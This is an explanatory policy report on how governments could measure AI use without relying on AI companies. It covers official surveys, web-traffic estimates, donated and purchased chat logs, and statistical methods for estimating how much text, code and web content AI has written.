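# How governments could monitor AI use without company cooperation, and what international transparency agreements could add

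## What AI usage data is and why governments lack it

AI usage data is information on who uses AI systems, how much, where and for what tasks. Labor economists want it to study employment, regulators want it to find out where harm occurs, and security officials want it about other countries. Governments hold little of it because the record of a chatbot conversation goes to the company that runs the service, and hardly anyone else sees it. Anthropic (2026), the US developer of the Claude models, describes this data as "concentrated in a handful of labs". A government that can't rely on those companies to cooperate has to use other evidence, such as surveys, web traffic, satellite images or chip sales, or use its legal powers. Agreements between states to publish or exchange AI data could give governments more information.

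### Who records what when someone uses AI

To train a model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, the developer feeds it text and adjusts its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and usage data concerns this stage. Models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) equates one token with roughly three-quarters of an English word. Companies generally charge by the token, much as utilities charge by metered electricity. A token count measures how much a customer used but not what the customer was doing.

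The company that trains a model is not always the one that runs it. The model host is the company whose computers run the model and so receive users' requests, while an application developer builds the software that people use. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT, but for some other products, different companies do them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the examples of Duolingo Max, a language-learning app whose users interact with OpenAI's GPT-4, and Mistral Large, a French company's model that Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud.

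Suppose a recruiter pastes a CV into a screening tool. The company that makes the tool knows the recruiter's account and employer, and it knows the task is CV screening because it designed the tool for that. Its software adds instructions to the CV and sends both to the host through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. The host knows the software company, its paying customer, but may never learn who the recruiter is. It can count the tokens, and it can read the prompt and the response for as long as it keeps them.

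How long the host keeps the text depends on the contract. By default, OpenAI stores API customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs it uses to detect abuse. Customers who get approval for "Zero Data Retention" can keep their content out of those logs. That option applies to content; OpenAI classes account details, usage statistics and billing information separately, as system data. So a host may well have a record of how many tokens a hospital group bought last year but not of what its doctors asked.

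A model's developer can know even less about its use than the host does. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs other companies' models on a service named Bedrock, and AWS states that those companies have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts. For some models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon keeps no request data either, according to AWS's *Data retention*, so neither company has the text afterwards. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, so Amazon stores prompts and responses for up to 30 days and may read them, but it doesn't pass them to Anthropic. Anthropic therefore couldn't produce a Bedrock conversation if an investigator served it with an order.

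Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make the problem worse. Many people use them through a cloud company, which still acts as a host. But firms and individuals can also run them on their own hardware, and Stein and colleagues point out that these small, scattered hosts make it difficult to collect data at scale. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report by Tanjaya and Pratt for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists this decentralization among the five main obstacles to documenting AI's effects. To address it, the report recommends research into methods, which suggests that nobody has a good one yet.

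### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues sort the information a government might want by where in this chain it arises. *Integration and model usage information* describes how models enter products and industries, including which application companies use which model and which sectors adopt models fastest. Model hosts usually hold it. *Application usage information* describes what people do with a particular product in its real setting, and application developers hold most of it. *Impact and incident information* covers effects on society, along with accidents and near-misses. Stein and colleagues think observation is usually a better way to gather this last kind than asking companies.

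They also list specific data points that governments could start requesting, each with its drawback. One is inference volume by industry, based on the standard codes that statistical offices already use to classify businesses. This would show a regulator whether a critical sector was coming to rely on AI, or on a single supplier, but it would also show competitors where the market has gaps. Another is the intended use of requests, such as CV screening or therapy, which would help regulators decide where to look first. A third is misuse statistics, meaning the requests a company declined and the accounts it closed. However, requiring companies to report the misuse they find would give them a reason to find less.

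Stein and colleagues note that data on the size of the user base and its total inference volume is coarse, and that a survey may suffice to collect it. A government could therefore approximate some of the data companies hold without their cooperation.

The paper's main argument is for linking the three kinds of data. Recruiters' heavy use of AI doesn't prove harm, and neither does a laboratory test in which a model ranks CVs differently depending on the applicant's name. If a regulator also knew that a few systems screened applicants for a large share of employers, it would have grounds to worry that the same people were losing out at many employers at once.

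### The use case information gap

In *Grounding AI Policy*, Nicholas (2024), a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties organization, calls this shortage a "use case information gap". Researchers had catalogued many things that could go wrong with general-purpose AI but had no way to tell which were happening. Companies let outsiders probe their models for dangerous behavior, but this testing shows what a model will do when an expert provokes it, not how the public ordinarily uses it.

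Regulators of social media did not face quite this difficulty, because much of what people do there is public. Nicholas recalls a craze, spread on social platforms, in which teenagers and children ate laundry detergent capsules. No one had predicted it, but journalists and researchers could see the videos, and health officials could respond. If a chatbot recommended something equally strange and dangerous, it would do so in thousands of separate private conversations, and the first public sign might be hospital admissions with no obvious common cause.

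The lack of usage data affects ordinary decisions too. In 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections, after testers found that leading chatbots gave wrong polling places and registration rules. Whether that was a good decision depends on how many people had been asking Gemini about elections and what they would consult instead, and as Nicholas notes, nobody outside the company could tell.

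Companies have reasons to withhold the logs, some of them good. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and employees paste in confidential documents. Rivals could learn from the logs. Nicholas cites a Berkeley team that spent about $300 to turn Meta's LLaMA model into a chatbot, using 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. The logs could also embarrass a company if they show that its product works less well than advertised or that customers use it for unsavory things.

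Even with complete logs, a government could not always tell legitimate use from misuse. A small business owner and a fraudster might send the same request for a polite email about an overdue payment.

### What companies publish, and whom they leave out

When Nicholas wrote in August 2024, no major AI company had published meaningful figures on usage patterns. Chatterji and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, have since reported that by July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. The team sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and used automated classifiers to sort them by purpose, so that no researcher read any. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

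The sample excludes users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, users who gave their age as under 18, and people who used ChatGPT without logging in. It also excludes deleted conversations, deactivated or banned accounts, and the business, enterprise and education plans. Most of these exclusions are defensible on privacy grounds, but together they remove the schoolchildren and office workers whom ministries would ask about first, and the banned accounts, where misuse is most likely to appear.

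OpenAI now updates the figures regularly. The October 26, 2026 edition of its *Signals individual data* covers messages up to September 2026 on the four plans that individuals buy or use for free. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that it "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". A separate dataset covers organizations. Some of the detail is useful to national governments. For example, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that people over 35 had increased their share of messages by more than ten percentage points within a year in France and Czechia. But the world map in the October edition ranks countries by messages per person, so a government can see whether its country is ahead of a neighbor but not by how much.

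Anthropic's counterpart is its Economic Index, a series of reports and a public dashboard that Anthropic last updated on June 26, 2026. For the June report, Anthropic (2026) replaced its earlier seven-day samples with continuous sampling, which showed that recipe requests peak at 6 p.m. and that tax questions reached eight times their usual May share on the eve of the US filing deadline. The report covers chat, the company's tools for longer tasks, and its API, whose traffic comes mostly from businesses, as Anthropic (2026) noted in January. It counts only API requests made directly through Anthropic, so it leaves out, for example, a bank that uses Claude through Amazon.

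The same report includes a survey of about 9,700 users, whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage. Only 12% of respondents were women, and roughly 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment. Anthropic says the survey does not represent the general population.

Data on one company's customers is a poor guide to another's. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, whereas an earlier Anthropic analysis they cite put it at 33% of work-related Claude conversations. The two figures have different denominators, and the researchers attribute part of the difference to the kinds of people who use each product. A government that extrapolated from either company to the whole country would badly misjudge how people there use AI.

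The data that companies release is also hard to verify. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says in Guo's article *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyzes real conversations to fill this gap. Anthropic has partly addressed the problem. In spring 2026 it let two university laboratories and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies and run them on roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received categories and percentages. Because nobody could read the conversations themselves, Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question could produce misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch. The company also found the pilot slow and expensive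 to run. Anthropic can withdraw this access, just as AI companies can withdraw the voluntary commitments on usage data that they made in New Delhi in February 2026.

*A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026) is the widest study of what the industry discloses. It analyzes 111 documents, including marketing material, technical documentation and formal reports, from six providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the research institute AI2. On the purposes and manner of use, 80% of the documents described what people could do with the system, while 39% described what people were doing with it. The documents seldom covered where and when people use AI, and none reported whether users were at home, at work or in the street. None examined harm that ordinary users cause by accident, although several discussed deliberate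 attackers. Each document treated its provider's product in isolation, so a person who uses three chatbots appears as three unrelated users or not at all.

The documents were weak on methods throughout. About a third didn't describe their methods, and only 11 drew on large-scale analysis of logs. Balayn and colleagues found companies inferring a user's occupation from the topic of the conversation, and in one case the size of the user's employer, which the logs didn't contain. Documents often reported user counts without defining a user, so someone who tried a chatbot once may count the same as someone who uses it all day.

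The documents they studied cover models up to about Claude 4 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's hourly data has since begun to show when people use AI. A deeper problem, which is harder to fix by publishing more data, is that each company chooses its own definitions, exclusions and dates, so the companies' figures can't be added up to get a national total.

### What "without cooperation" can mean

Stein and colleagues briefly note that voluntary disclosure also depends on goodwill, so the friendliest companies may supply the most information. A government can try to avoid this bias in three ways.

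A government can observe AI use from outside through traces that nobody has to hand over, such as visits to a chatbot's website, the style of published text, and the construction of data centers. The company can't refuse this observation, though it can sometimes hide its activity. Outside observation tends to show how much AI is used and where, but the government has to guess what it is used for.

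A government can ask third parties. Users can answer a survey or donate their chat histories, employers can report which AI tools they have bought, and an electricity utility knows how much power a site draws. This requires the third party's cooperation but not the AI company's, and the third party may not know the answer. For example, an employee may honestly say in a survey that they never use AI, unaware that their accounting software sends text to a language model.

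A government can also compel the company by law to provide data. Stein and colleagues point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer its surveys. Of the three routes, only compulsion reaches the detailed records, and even then the company still does the measuring. A court can't obtain text that the host deleted after 30 days or never stored, unless a law had already required the host to keep it. A foreign company with no local office may ignore the order.

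These routes depend on one another. Stein and colleagues observe that a legal demand works well only if the government already knows enough to target its request. A ministry that knows little about the market won't know which hosts to write to or what to ask them. Surveys and outside observation can provide that initial knowledge and later be used to check what companies report. All of this requires staff who can do the analysis, which is why Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed in 2021 that governments build a standing capacity to monitor AI.

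### Which questions need which data

How much this matters depends on what a government wants to find out. Four questions come up repeatedly, and answering them requires very different data.

| Question | Data that would help | Who holds it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI changing employment? | Use at work by sector, occupation and region, over several years | Hosts and application developers; in rougher form, employers and workers | Logs seldom record a user's occupation |
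| How much misuse occurs? | Declined requests, closed accounts, incident reports, sometimes conversations | Hosts and application developers; victims and police for incidents | Offenders hide, or run open-weight models themselves |
| How dependent is the country on a few suppliers? | Each host's share of a sector's inference; records of outages | Hosts; the organizations that rely on them | Commercial secrecy |
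| How capable are other countries? | Computing capacity, chips and electricity abroad | Foreign companies and governments | No legal authority over either |

Coarse data is enough to study how AI affects employment. An economist comparing regions needs consistent figures over time far more than exact ones, and doesn't need to read anyone's conversations. Surveys can provide much of this data if they capture AI use inside companies, which the best-known datasets from AI companies leave out or report separately.

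Misuse, by contrast, is hard to detect with surveys because it is rare. A survey of 10,000 people is unlikely to include someone planning a fraud, and anyone who was would be unlikely to answer truthfully. The companies' records are therefore hard to replace for this purpose. They are also the most intrusive records to use, because searching the logs for a few offenders means processing the conversations of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

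People as well as industries can become dependent on AI, and personal dependence is difficult to see in aggregate data. Chatterji and colleagues classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as concerning relationships and personal reflection. At June 2025 volumes, that is still about 50 million messages a day, but the percentage doesn't show whether a great many people ask for advice once or a much smaller number talk to the chatbot every night. To find out, a researcher would have to follow individual users over months, with their consent or under strict safeguards.

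Governments need a different kind of evidence to assess another country's AI capability. They can learn little from what people there ask their chatbots about what its laboratories can train or how many AI agents its government could run, because those depend on chips and electricity. A ministry can't require a data center abroad to answer a questionnaire, but the data center still needs land, cooling equipment and a grid connection, which satellites can photograph.

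## Counting users through surveys, web traffic and donated conversations

Surveys and web traffic mostly show a government how many people in its country use AI. Donated conversations show what people use AI for, but they come from far fewer people.

### Official surveys

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, added questions about generative AI to its yearly household survey in 2025. National statistical institutes surveyed about 330,000 people aged 16 to 74, asking whether they had used tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Midjourney in the last three months to create content such as text, images, code or videos, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). A third had. National figures in Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) range from 18% in Romania to 48% in Denmark. Use varied even more by age, from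 64% of people aged 16 to 24 to 7% of those aged 65 to 74.

A survey also reaches people who don't use AI and so don't appear in a company's logs. Among the non-users Eurostat surveyed, 64% said they didn't feel the need to use AI tools, and 9% did not know the tools existed. Such figures would help a ministry decide whether to pay for AI training.

The survey is slow, though. Most countries interview people in the second quarter and ask about the preceding three months. Eurostat released the EU-wide figure in mid-December 2025, as Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025) reported, and published a fuller analysis the following April. The next update is due in April 2027, when the analysis's current figures will be about two years old.

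The US Census Bureau publishes results much faster, but it surveys businesses. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey produces results every two weeks and represents all US employers except farms, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). From September 2023 to October 2025, the survey asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services" (quoted in the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*). A plumbing company that wrote its emails with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the bureau changed the question to ask about use in any business function, and reported use almost doubled, according to TechInformed. Much of that increase came from the new question, so a chart that joined the two periods would exaggerate the growth in AI adoption.

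Under the new wording, between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 37%. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows a similar pattern in readings up to August 9, 2026, with about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest using AI.

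Because large firms use AI more, it matters whether a statistician counts firms or workers. If one firm with 90 workers uses AI and nine firms with 10 workers each do not, then 10% of firms use AI, but half of all workers have an employer that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special set of AI questions that the bureau asked over the winter, puts use at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. The figure is higher still in a survey of individuals cited by Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. About 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, some of them presumably without their employer's knowledge. The St. Louis Fed's economists argue that most of the disagreement between surveys of firms comes from differences in measurement.

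International comparisons are risky for the same reason. Eurostat's separate survey of businesses found that 20% of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023 (Eurostat, *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union*, 2026). The American figure is almost identical, but the Census Bureau also includes smaller firms.

The American survey also asks firms whether they plan to use AI, which gives a government some warning of change. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June actual use had reached roughly that level, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The forecast for the first half of 2026 was a little too high. More than 20% of firms expected to use AI, but the measured share never exceeded 20% through May.

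None of these figures measures how much AI anyone uses. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that surveys typically record whether a firm has adopted AI, but not the type or value of what it uses. A firm where one manager tried a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has automated its call center. The two UK surveys they compare found similar shares of firms using or testing AI, 20% and 19%. But 60% of firms in one survey and 51% in the other fell under "not applicable", so the surveys classified the remaining firms differently.

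People are also unreliable about what they use AI for. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared participants' descriptions of their chatbot use with chat histories they donated. It focused on "oracle" uses, in which someone asks a model to answer a subjective personal question. When an oracle use was among a person's three most common uses, that person had ranked it in their bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. After seeing the analysis, 92% of participants agreed that it reflected their use accurately, so many had probably just not thought of these conversations when answering. A survey would therefore be a poor way to find out how many people consult chatbots about their private lives.

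### Visits to chatbot websites

Web traffic is a quicker way to count users. OECD.AI, the AI policy team of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, built a monthly measure from it and describes the method in *How people are using GenAI chatbots*.

The data comes from Similarweb, a company that sells estimates of how many people visit websites. Similarweb tracks the browsing of an anonymized panel of millions of internet users, and has some demographic details about them. It combines this with public information and visitor data that website owners and data aggregators share to estimate each site's total traffic.

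OECD.AI used Similarweb's counts of monthly unique visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so a person who opens ChatGPT 40 times in March counts once. The team also removed the overlap between sites to avoid counting a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. For example, if 20 people in a village of 100 visited ChatGPT, 10 visited Gemini and 6 of them visited both, the village has 24 chatbot users. The team left out other chatbots, reasoning that their users almost always visit one of the big three as well. It then divided the number of visitors in each country by the country's population, using projections from the International Monetary Fund.

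The results cover 37 countries from February 2024 to March 2026. On average, use rose from about 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. In Singapore, it rose from 36% to 63%. The average visit also lengthened, from about 4.5 minutes in mid-2024 to more than 5.5 minutes in early 2026. Similarweb's data also gives a rough idea of what people use AI for, because it shows which other sites they visit. Claude's visitors tend to go to programming sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, while ChatGPT's visitors tend to go to YouTube and Instagram.

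The team checked the measure against Eurostat's survey and estimates from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. Across countries, the correlation was 0.63 with Eurostat and 0.78 with Microsoft, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A correlation of 0.63 means that web traffic accounts for roughly 40% (0.63 squared) of the variation between countries in Eurostat's figures. That is enough to distinguish countries with heavy use from those with light use, but not to rank two countries with similar use. The closer match with Microsoft is weaker support than it looks, because Microsoft doesn't ask people directly either. It scales up its own usage data with assumptions about market share and internet access.

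The levels also differ. OECD.AI found that an average of 27% of the population used the chatbots in the last quarter of 2025, while Eurostat found that 33% of people had used generative AI. Much of that gap could come from the definitions. Suppose that 24 people in 100 use AI every month and 9 others use it once a quarter. A survey that asks about the past three months counts all 33. A monthly count includes the 24 regular users and, if the other nine spread their visits evenly, three of them each month. The monthly average is then 27%, which is consistent with the quarterly figure of 33%.

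That example accounts for the whole gap only because its numbers were chosen for convenience. The real figures also differ because OECD.AI divides by the entire population, including small children, while Eurostat covers only people aged 16 to 74, and the two averages cover different countries. Some of Eurostat's respondents may also have counted the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results.

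The larger problem is that web traffic excludes people who use a chatbot only through its phone app, AI embedded in other software, and business use through APIs. A hospital that sends 10,000 patient letters a day to a model through an API would add nothing to the count. If firms move their staff from chatbot websites to built-in assistants, the measure could fall while AI use rises. The measure also fails in small countries, where the panel is too small. Estonia and Malta, which tied for second place in the EU in Eurostat's survey, are both missing.

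### Donated conversations

Researchers can obtain conversations without going through an AI company by asking users to donate them. The WildChat project let people use ChatGPT through a public service if they first agreed to the collection and release of their conversations (Zu 2026, *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*). Other projects ask for existing chat histories. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and 300 people used that right to donate about 138,000 conversations for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 American undergraduates were each paid $10 for a full export of their account. A full export is better evidence than a selection because donors don't pick which conversations to share based on how they look.

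Reuel's AI Observatory pooled seven datasets that researchers had collected with users' consent. Guo reports that it contains 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. The conversations have 85,633 turns, each consisting of a prompt and its response. ChatGPT received that many messages about every three seconds at the volume OpenAI reported for July 2025. The Observatory's strength is its breadth, as it applies one set of categories to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

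This also let the project test how a company's methods shape its published results. The AI Observatory found that Anthropic's filtering method would exclude 48% of the Observatory's material. With that much removed, a use that makes up 10% of all conversations would rise to about 19% if the filter kept every one of them, or disappear from the statistics if the filter dropped them all. The filter may exclude a larger or smaller share of Anthropic's own traffic. A company can have good reasons to filter, such as wanting to study only work, but readers may mistake the filtered percentages for a description of everything people do with AI.

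The Observatory's own material may not be typical, since it comes from people who agreed to take part. The evidence on how much volunteers differ from other users is mixed. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their logs from Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, with participants who declined. Donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and told them more about themselves. The study corrected for this with a Heckman selection model, which first estimates how likely each person was to donate and then adjusts the results. The correction is only as good as the first estimate, and a government would need some information about the people who refused in order to make it.

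*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found much less difference between donors and non-donors. The researchers went back to 767 established ChatGPT users to ask for another donation. The 425 who donated had reported using ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who did not. But all 767 had already come through earlier rounds of selection. When the researchers surveyed 500 people from the wider pool of participants, 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly, while the Pew Research Center found that only 49% of US adults used chatbots at all, as reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). So most of the bias may arise when people sign up for online research, and comparing donors with non-donors inside the panel won't reveal it.

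How researchers collect conversations also affects the results. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applied the Observatory's categories to three public datasets. Requests for information appeared in 33.5% of conversations from WildChat, 42% from LMSYS, a site where people compare models, and 57.8% from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared. A government that used one of these datasets to estimate national usage could be wrong by a factor of nearly two. Anthropic argues in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that public datasets skew toward casual use. It has an obvious interest in the comparison, but it is probably right, because few employees are free to donate conversations that contain their employer's documents.

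Some apparent users may be programs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later part of WildChat, caused by programs sending large numbers of prompts from identical templates for tasks such as translation. Free access had evidently attracted people who wanted an API without paying for it. The paper restricted its main analysis to conversations before September 2024 and removed 677,000 conversations that probably came from shared networks.

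Much larger collections now exist. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzed 3.4 million of the ChatGPT conversations that 73,852 people in the United States shared over the year to June 2026. A sample this large lets researchers study rare subjects and small groups, such as mothers who ask about a child's health, but the volunteers may still not be typical. Here too, the results depend on definitions. Health was the main subject of 10% of the conversations, but a classifier that checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support, found it in 22%.

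Donated conversations are most useful for finding out which uses exist and for following the same people over time. They are weak evidence of how common a use is in the population unless the donors come from a random sample and enough of the people invited agree to donate.

### What a government would have to buy or build

Surveys need the least new infrastructure, because statistical offices already have samples and interviewers. The offices would need to add questions about how often and how long people use AI, and ask them more than once a year. When an office rewords a question, it could give the old and new versions to random halves of the sample for a few months, so that analysts can link the two series. For businesses, Coyle and Poquiz recommend collecting data on purchases of AI services, which statistical offices currently group with other software. These data would show how much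 firms spend on AI, but not how they use free versions.

For web traffic, a government could subscribe to a service such as Similarweb and hire a few analysts, but it would then depend on that company. OECD.AI acknowledges that its estimates rely entirely on Similarweb's data and are subject to the biases of its panel and methods, neither of which a customer can fully inspect. If the company recruits a different kind of panelist or changes its model, the national figure may jump, and the statistical office may not know why. The company could also raise its prices or drop a small country that brings in little revenue. As a safeguard, a government could ask a few thousand survey respondents each year which chatbots they had visited, on the web and in apps, and compare the answers with the vendor's estimates. Or it could recruit its own browsing panel from a random sample, which would cost more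 and would be too small to track minor chatbots.

Conversations are also for sale. MFour, an American market research company, sells ChatGPT conversations from a panel of consumers who have opted in, with one message per row. MFour (2026) reports that its panel contributed more than a million conversations between April 20 and May 11, 2026. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analyzes the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 US users recruited by another company, Measure Protocol. A ministry could probably obtain such data within weeks.

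A government should be wary of buying this data. MFour replaces names and places with placeholders, but each row carries a panelist number that links the message to the person's demographic details and to everything else the company collects about them. Removing names may not be enough to hide who someone is. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) did not publish its conversations, even though names and contact details were stripped on participants' own devices before upload, because the combination of life events a person mentions over several years can identify them. A government that bought such a dataset would in effect hold a file on what particular citizens tell their chatbots, which they may not have agreed to when they signed up for market research.

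A public donation program could avoid the worst of this by inviting people from a random sample, removing names on their devices, keeping the conversations away from police and tax authorities, and publishing only totals. Paying 10,000 donors the $10 that the American students received would cost $100,000, although ordinary adults may want more and recruiting them would cost extra. The program would also rely on AI companies to let users export their histories. The GDPR requires this in the EU, but a company could remove the export button in a country without such a law.

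## Detecting AI use in text, code and network traffic

Text, software code and internet traffic carry traces of AI use, which a government can measure without surveying people or asking them to donate their AI conversations. Governments already hold some of this text, such as complaints, grant applications and bids for public contracts.

### Estimating a share without judging any one document

Language models use some words, such as "delves", more often than people do. Finding "delves" in one letter proves little, because people used the word before ChatGPT existed. But if the word suddenly becomes more common across a collection of 100,000 letters, AI is the likely cause, and a statistician can estimate what share of the letters AI wrote without identifying which ones.

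The calculation treats the collection as a mixture of human and AI text. If a is the share that AI wrote, then:

observed rate = (1 − a) × human rate + a × AI rate

Solving for a gives:

a = (observed rate − human rate) ÷ (AI rate − human rate)

Suppose a word appears in 2% of human texts, 10% of AI texts and 4% of the sample. Then a, the AI-written share of the sample, is (4 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 25%. The statistician can count the 4% but has to estimate the other two rates. If people have picked up the word and now use it in 3% of their own texts, the same sample gives (4 − 3) ÷ (10 − 3), or about 14%, nearly halving the estimate. Researchers use many words to limit the effect of any one, but that doesn't help if people's use of the whole list shifts.

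Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied this approach to four kinds of English text: 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 corporate press releases, 304 million job postings and 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams. For the human rates, they counted words in documents written before ChatGPT. For the AI rates, they had GPT-3.5 reduce human documents to bullet points and then expand the points into full text, which produced AI writing on the same subjects. They then looked for the value of *a* that best fit the later documents.

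By August 2024, AI had written or substantially changed about 18% of the complaint text. The share was about 14% for UN press releases that autumn and 16% to 24% for the corporate press releases, depending on the distribution service. In small firms' job postings from October 2023, it was 14% for firms founded after 2015 and 4% for those founded before 1980. In the full set of postings, which large firms dominate, it was 3% to 4%. Surveys find AI use most common in large firms, but these firms may still reuse job advertisements they wrote years ago.

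To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI texts in known proportions. The estimates were always too high, by at most 3.3 percentage points. For a set of UN releases with 10% AI text, the estimate was 13.1%, so the real UN figure for 2024 may have been closer to 11% than 14%. However, the AI texts in the test were unedited. The method can miss AI text that a person has heavily edited, so Liang and colleagues suggest treating their results as a lower bound.

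In all four collections, the share rose quickly in 2023 and then leveled off. Perhaps everyone who wanted to write with AI was already doing so, or perhaps text from newer models had become harder to recognize. The method can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Does it still work on newer models?

Detection works for English prose, provided that researchers keep updating the word lists and baselines. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) found a way to estimate AI use without measuring how often the listed words appear in AI text, a rate that depends heavily on the model and prompts researchers choose. They note that two earlier teams, which generated their own AI text, estimated AI use at 35% and 18% for the same computer science abstracts.

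Holzwarth and colleagues extended the 2018–2022 trends of 379 words that AI favors to predict how often people would have used each word without AI. They predicted that "these" would appear in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, AI must have helped with at least (50 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33), or 25%, of abstracts. Counting papers that contain any word from a larger set raises this minimum. With the best set, 89% of full papers in December 2025 showed signs of AI assistance.

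That number is much higher than Liang and colleagues' partly because a whole paper counts if it contains one AI-edited passage. In random 255-word extracts from the papers' methods sections, the figure was 32%. A government that publishes such statistics has to say whether it is counting sentences or documents.

The prediction of human word use gets less reliable every year. If people's own use of "these" had risen to 40%, the minimum would fall from 25% to 17%. Some writers copy AI's style and others avoid words that might make their writing look AI-generated, and Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is larger. They believe both are small compared with direct editing by AI, and their results roughly agree with surveys of researchers. The words AI overuses also change as companies release new models, according to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026),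 so a fixed list goes out of date.

Comparing countries introduces another error. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied a single set of word rates to papers from 2021, when almost no papers contained AI text. This produced estimates of 0% to 1% AI text for Russia and 9% for the United States, where academics already wrote more like ChatGPT. The estimate for economics and management was 17%. When Wu and Yao calculated separate word rates for each country and field, the standard deviation of these errors fell from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

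Governments can also use detectors that classify one document at a time. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked general-purpose models who had written a text. Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones in English. The models were nearly as accurate on stories newer than their training data. They did worse when a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or polished the prose, which probably resembles ordinary office use more closely. The leading models recognized the AI prose in 77% to 81% of those cases.

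The mixture formula also works for detectors. The human rate becomes the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the AI rate the share of AI texts it catches. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate version of this correction and applied it to 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, which contain almost no AI text. Their main detector was supposed to flag 1% of human text, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language.

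Suppose this detector flags 20% of a set of English pages. Visokay and colleagues found that it catches about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text. Correcting for this and for the detector's 4.5% false positive rate, the estimated share of AI-generated pages is (20 − 4.5) ÷ (72.5 − 4.5), or about 23%.

An estimated 24% of all web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. AI writing on the web therefore did not level off, even if it did in complaints and press releases in 2024. The share of pages doesn't measure how many people use AI, because one marketing agency can publish thousands of pages.

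The evidence is much weaker outside English. The detector caught only 36% of AI text in other languages, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages for which the researchers had no test data. A government that works in Estonian or Greek would need to build its own test set, with text written by people before 2022 and text generated by current models.

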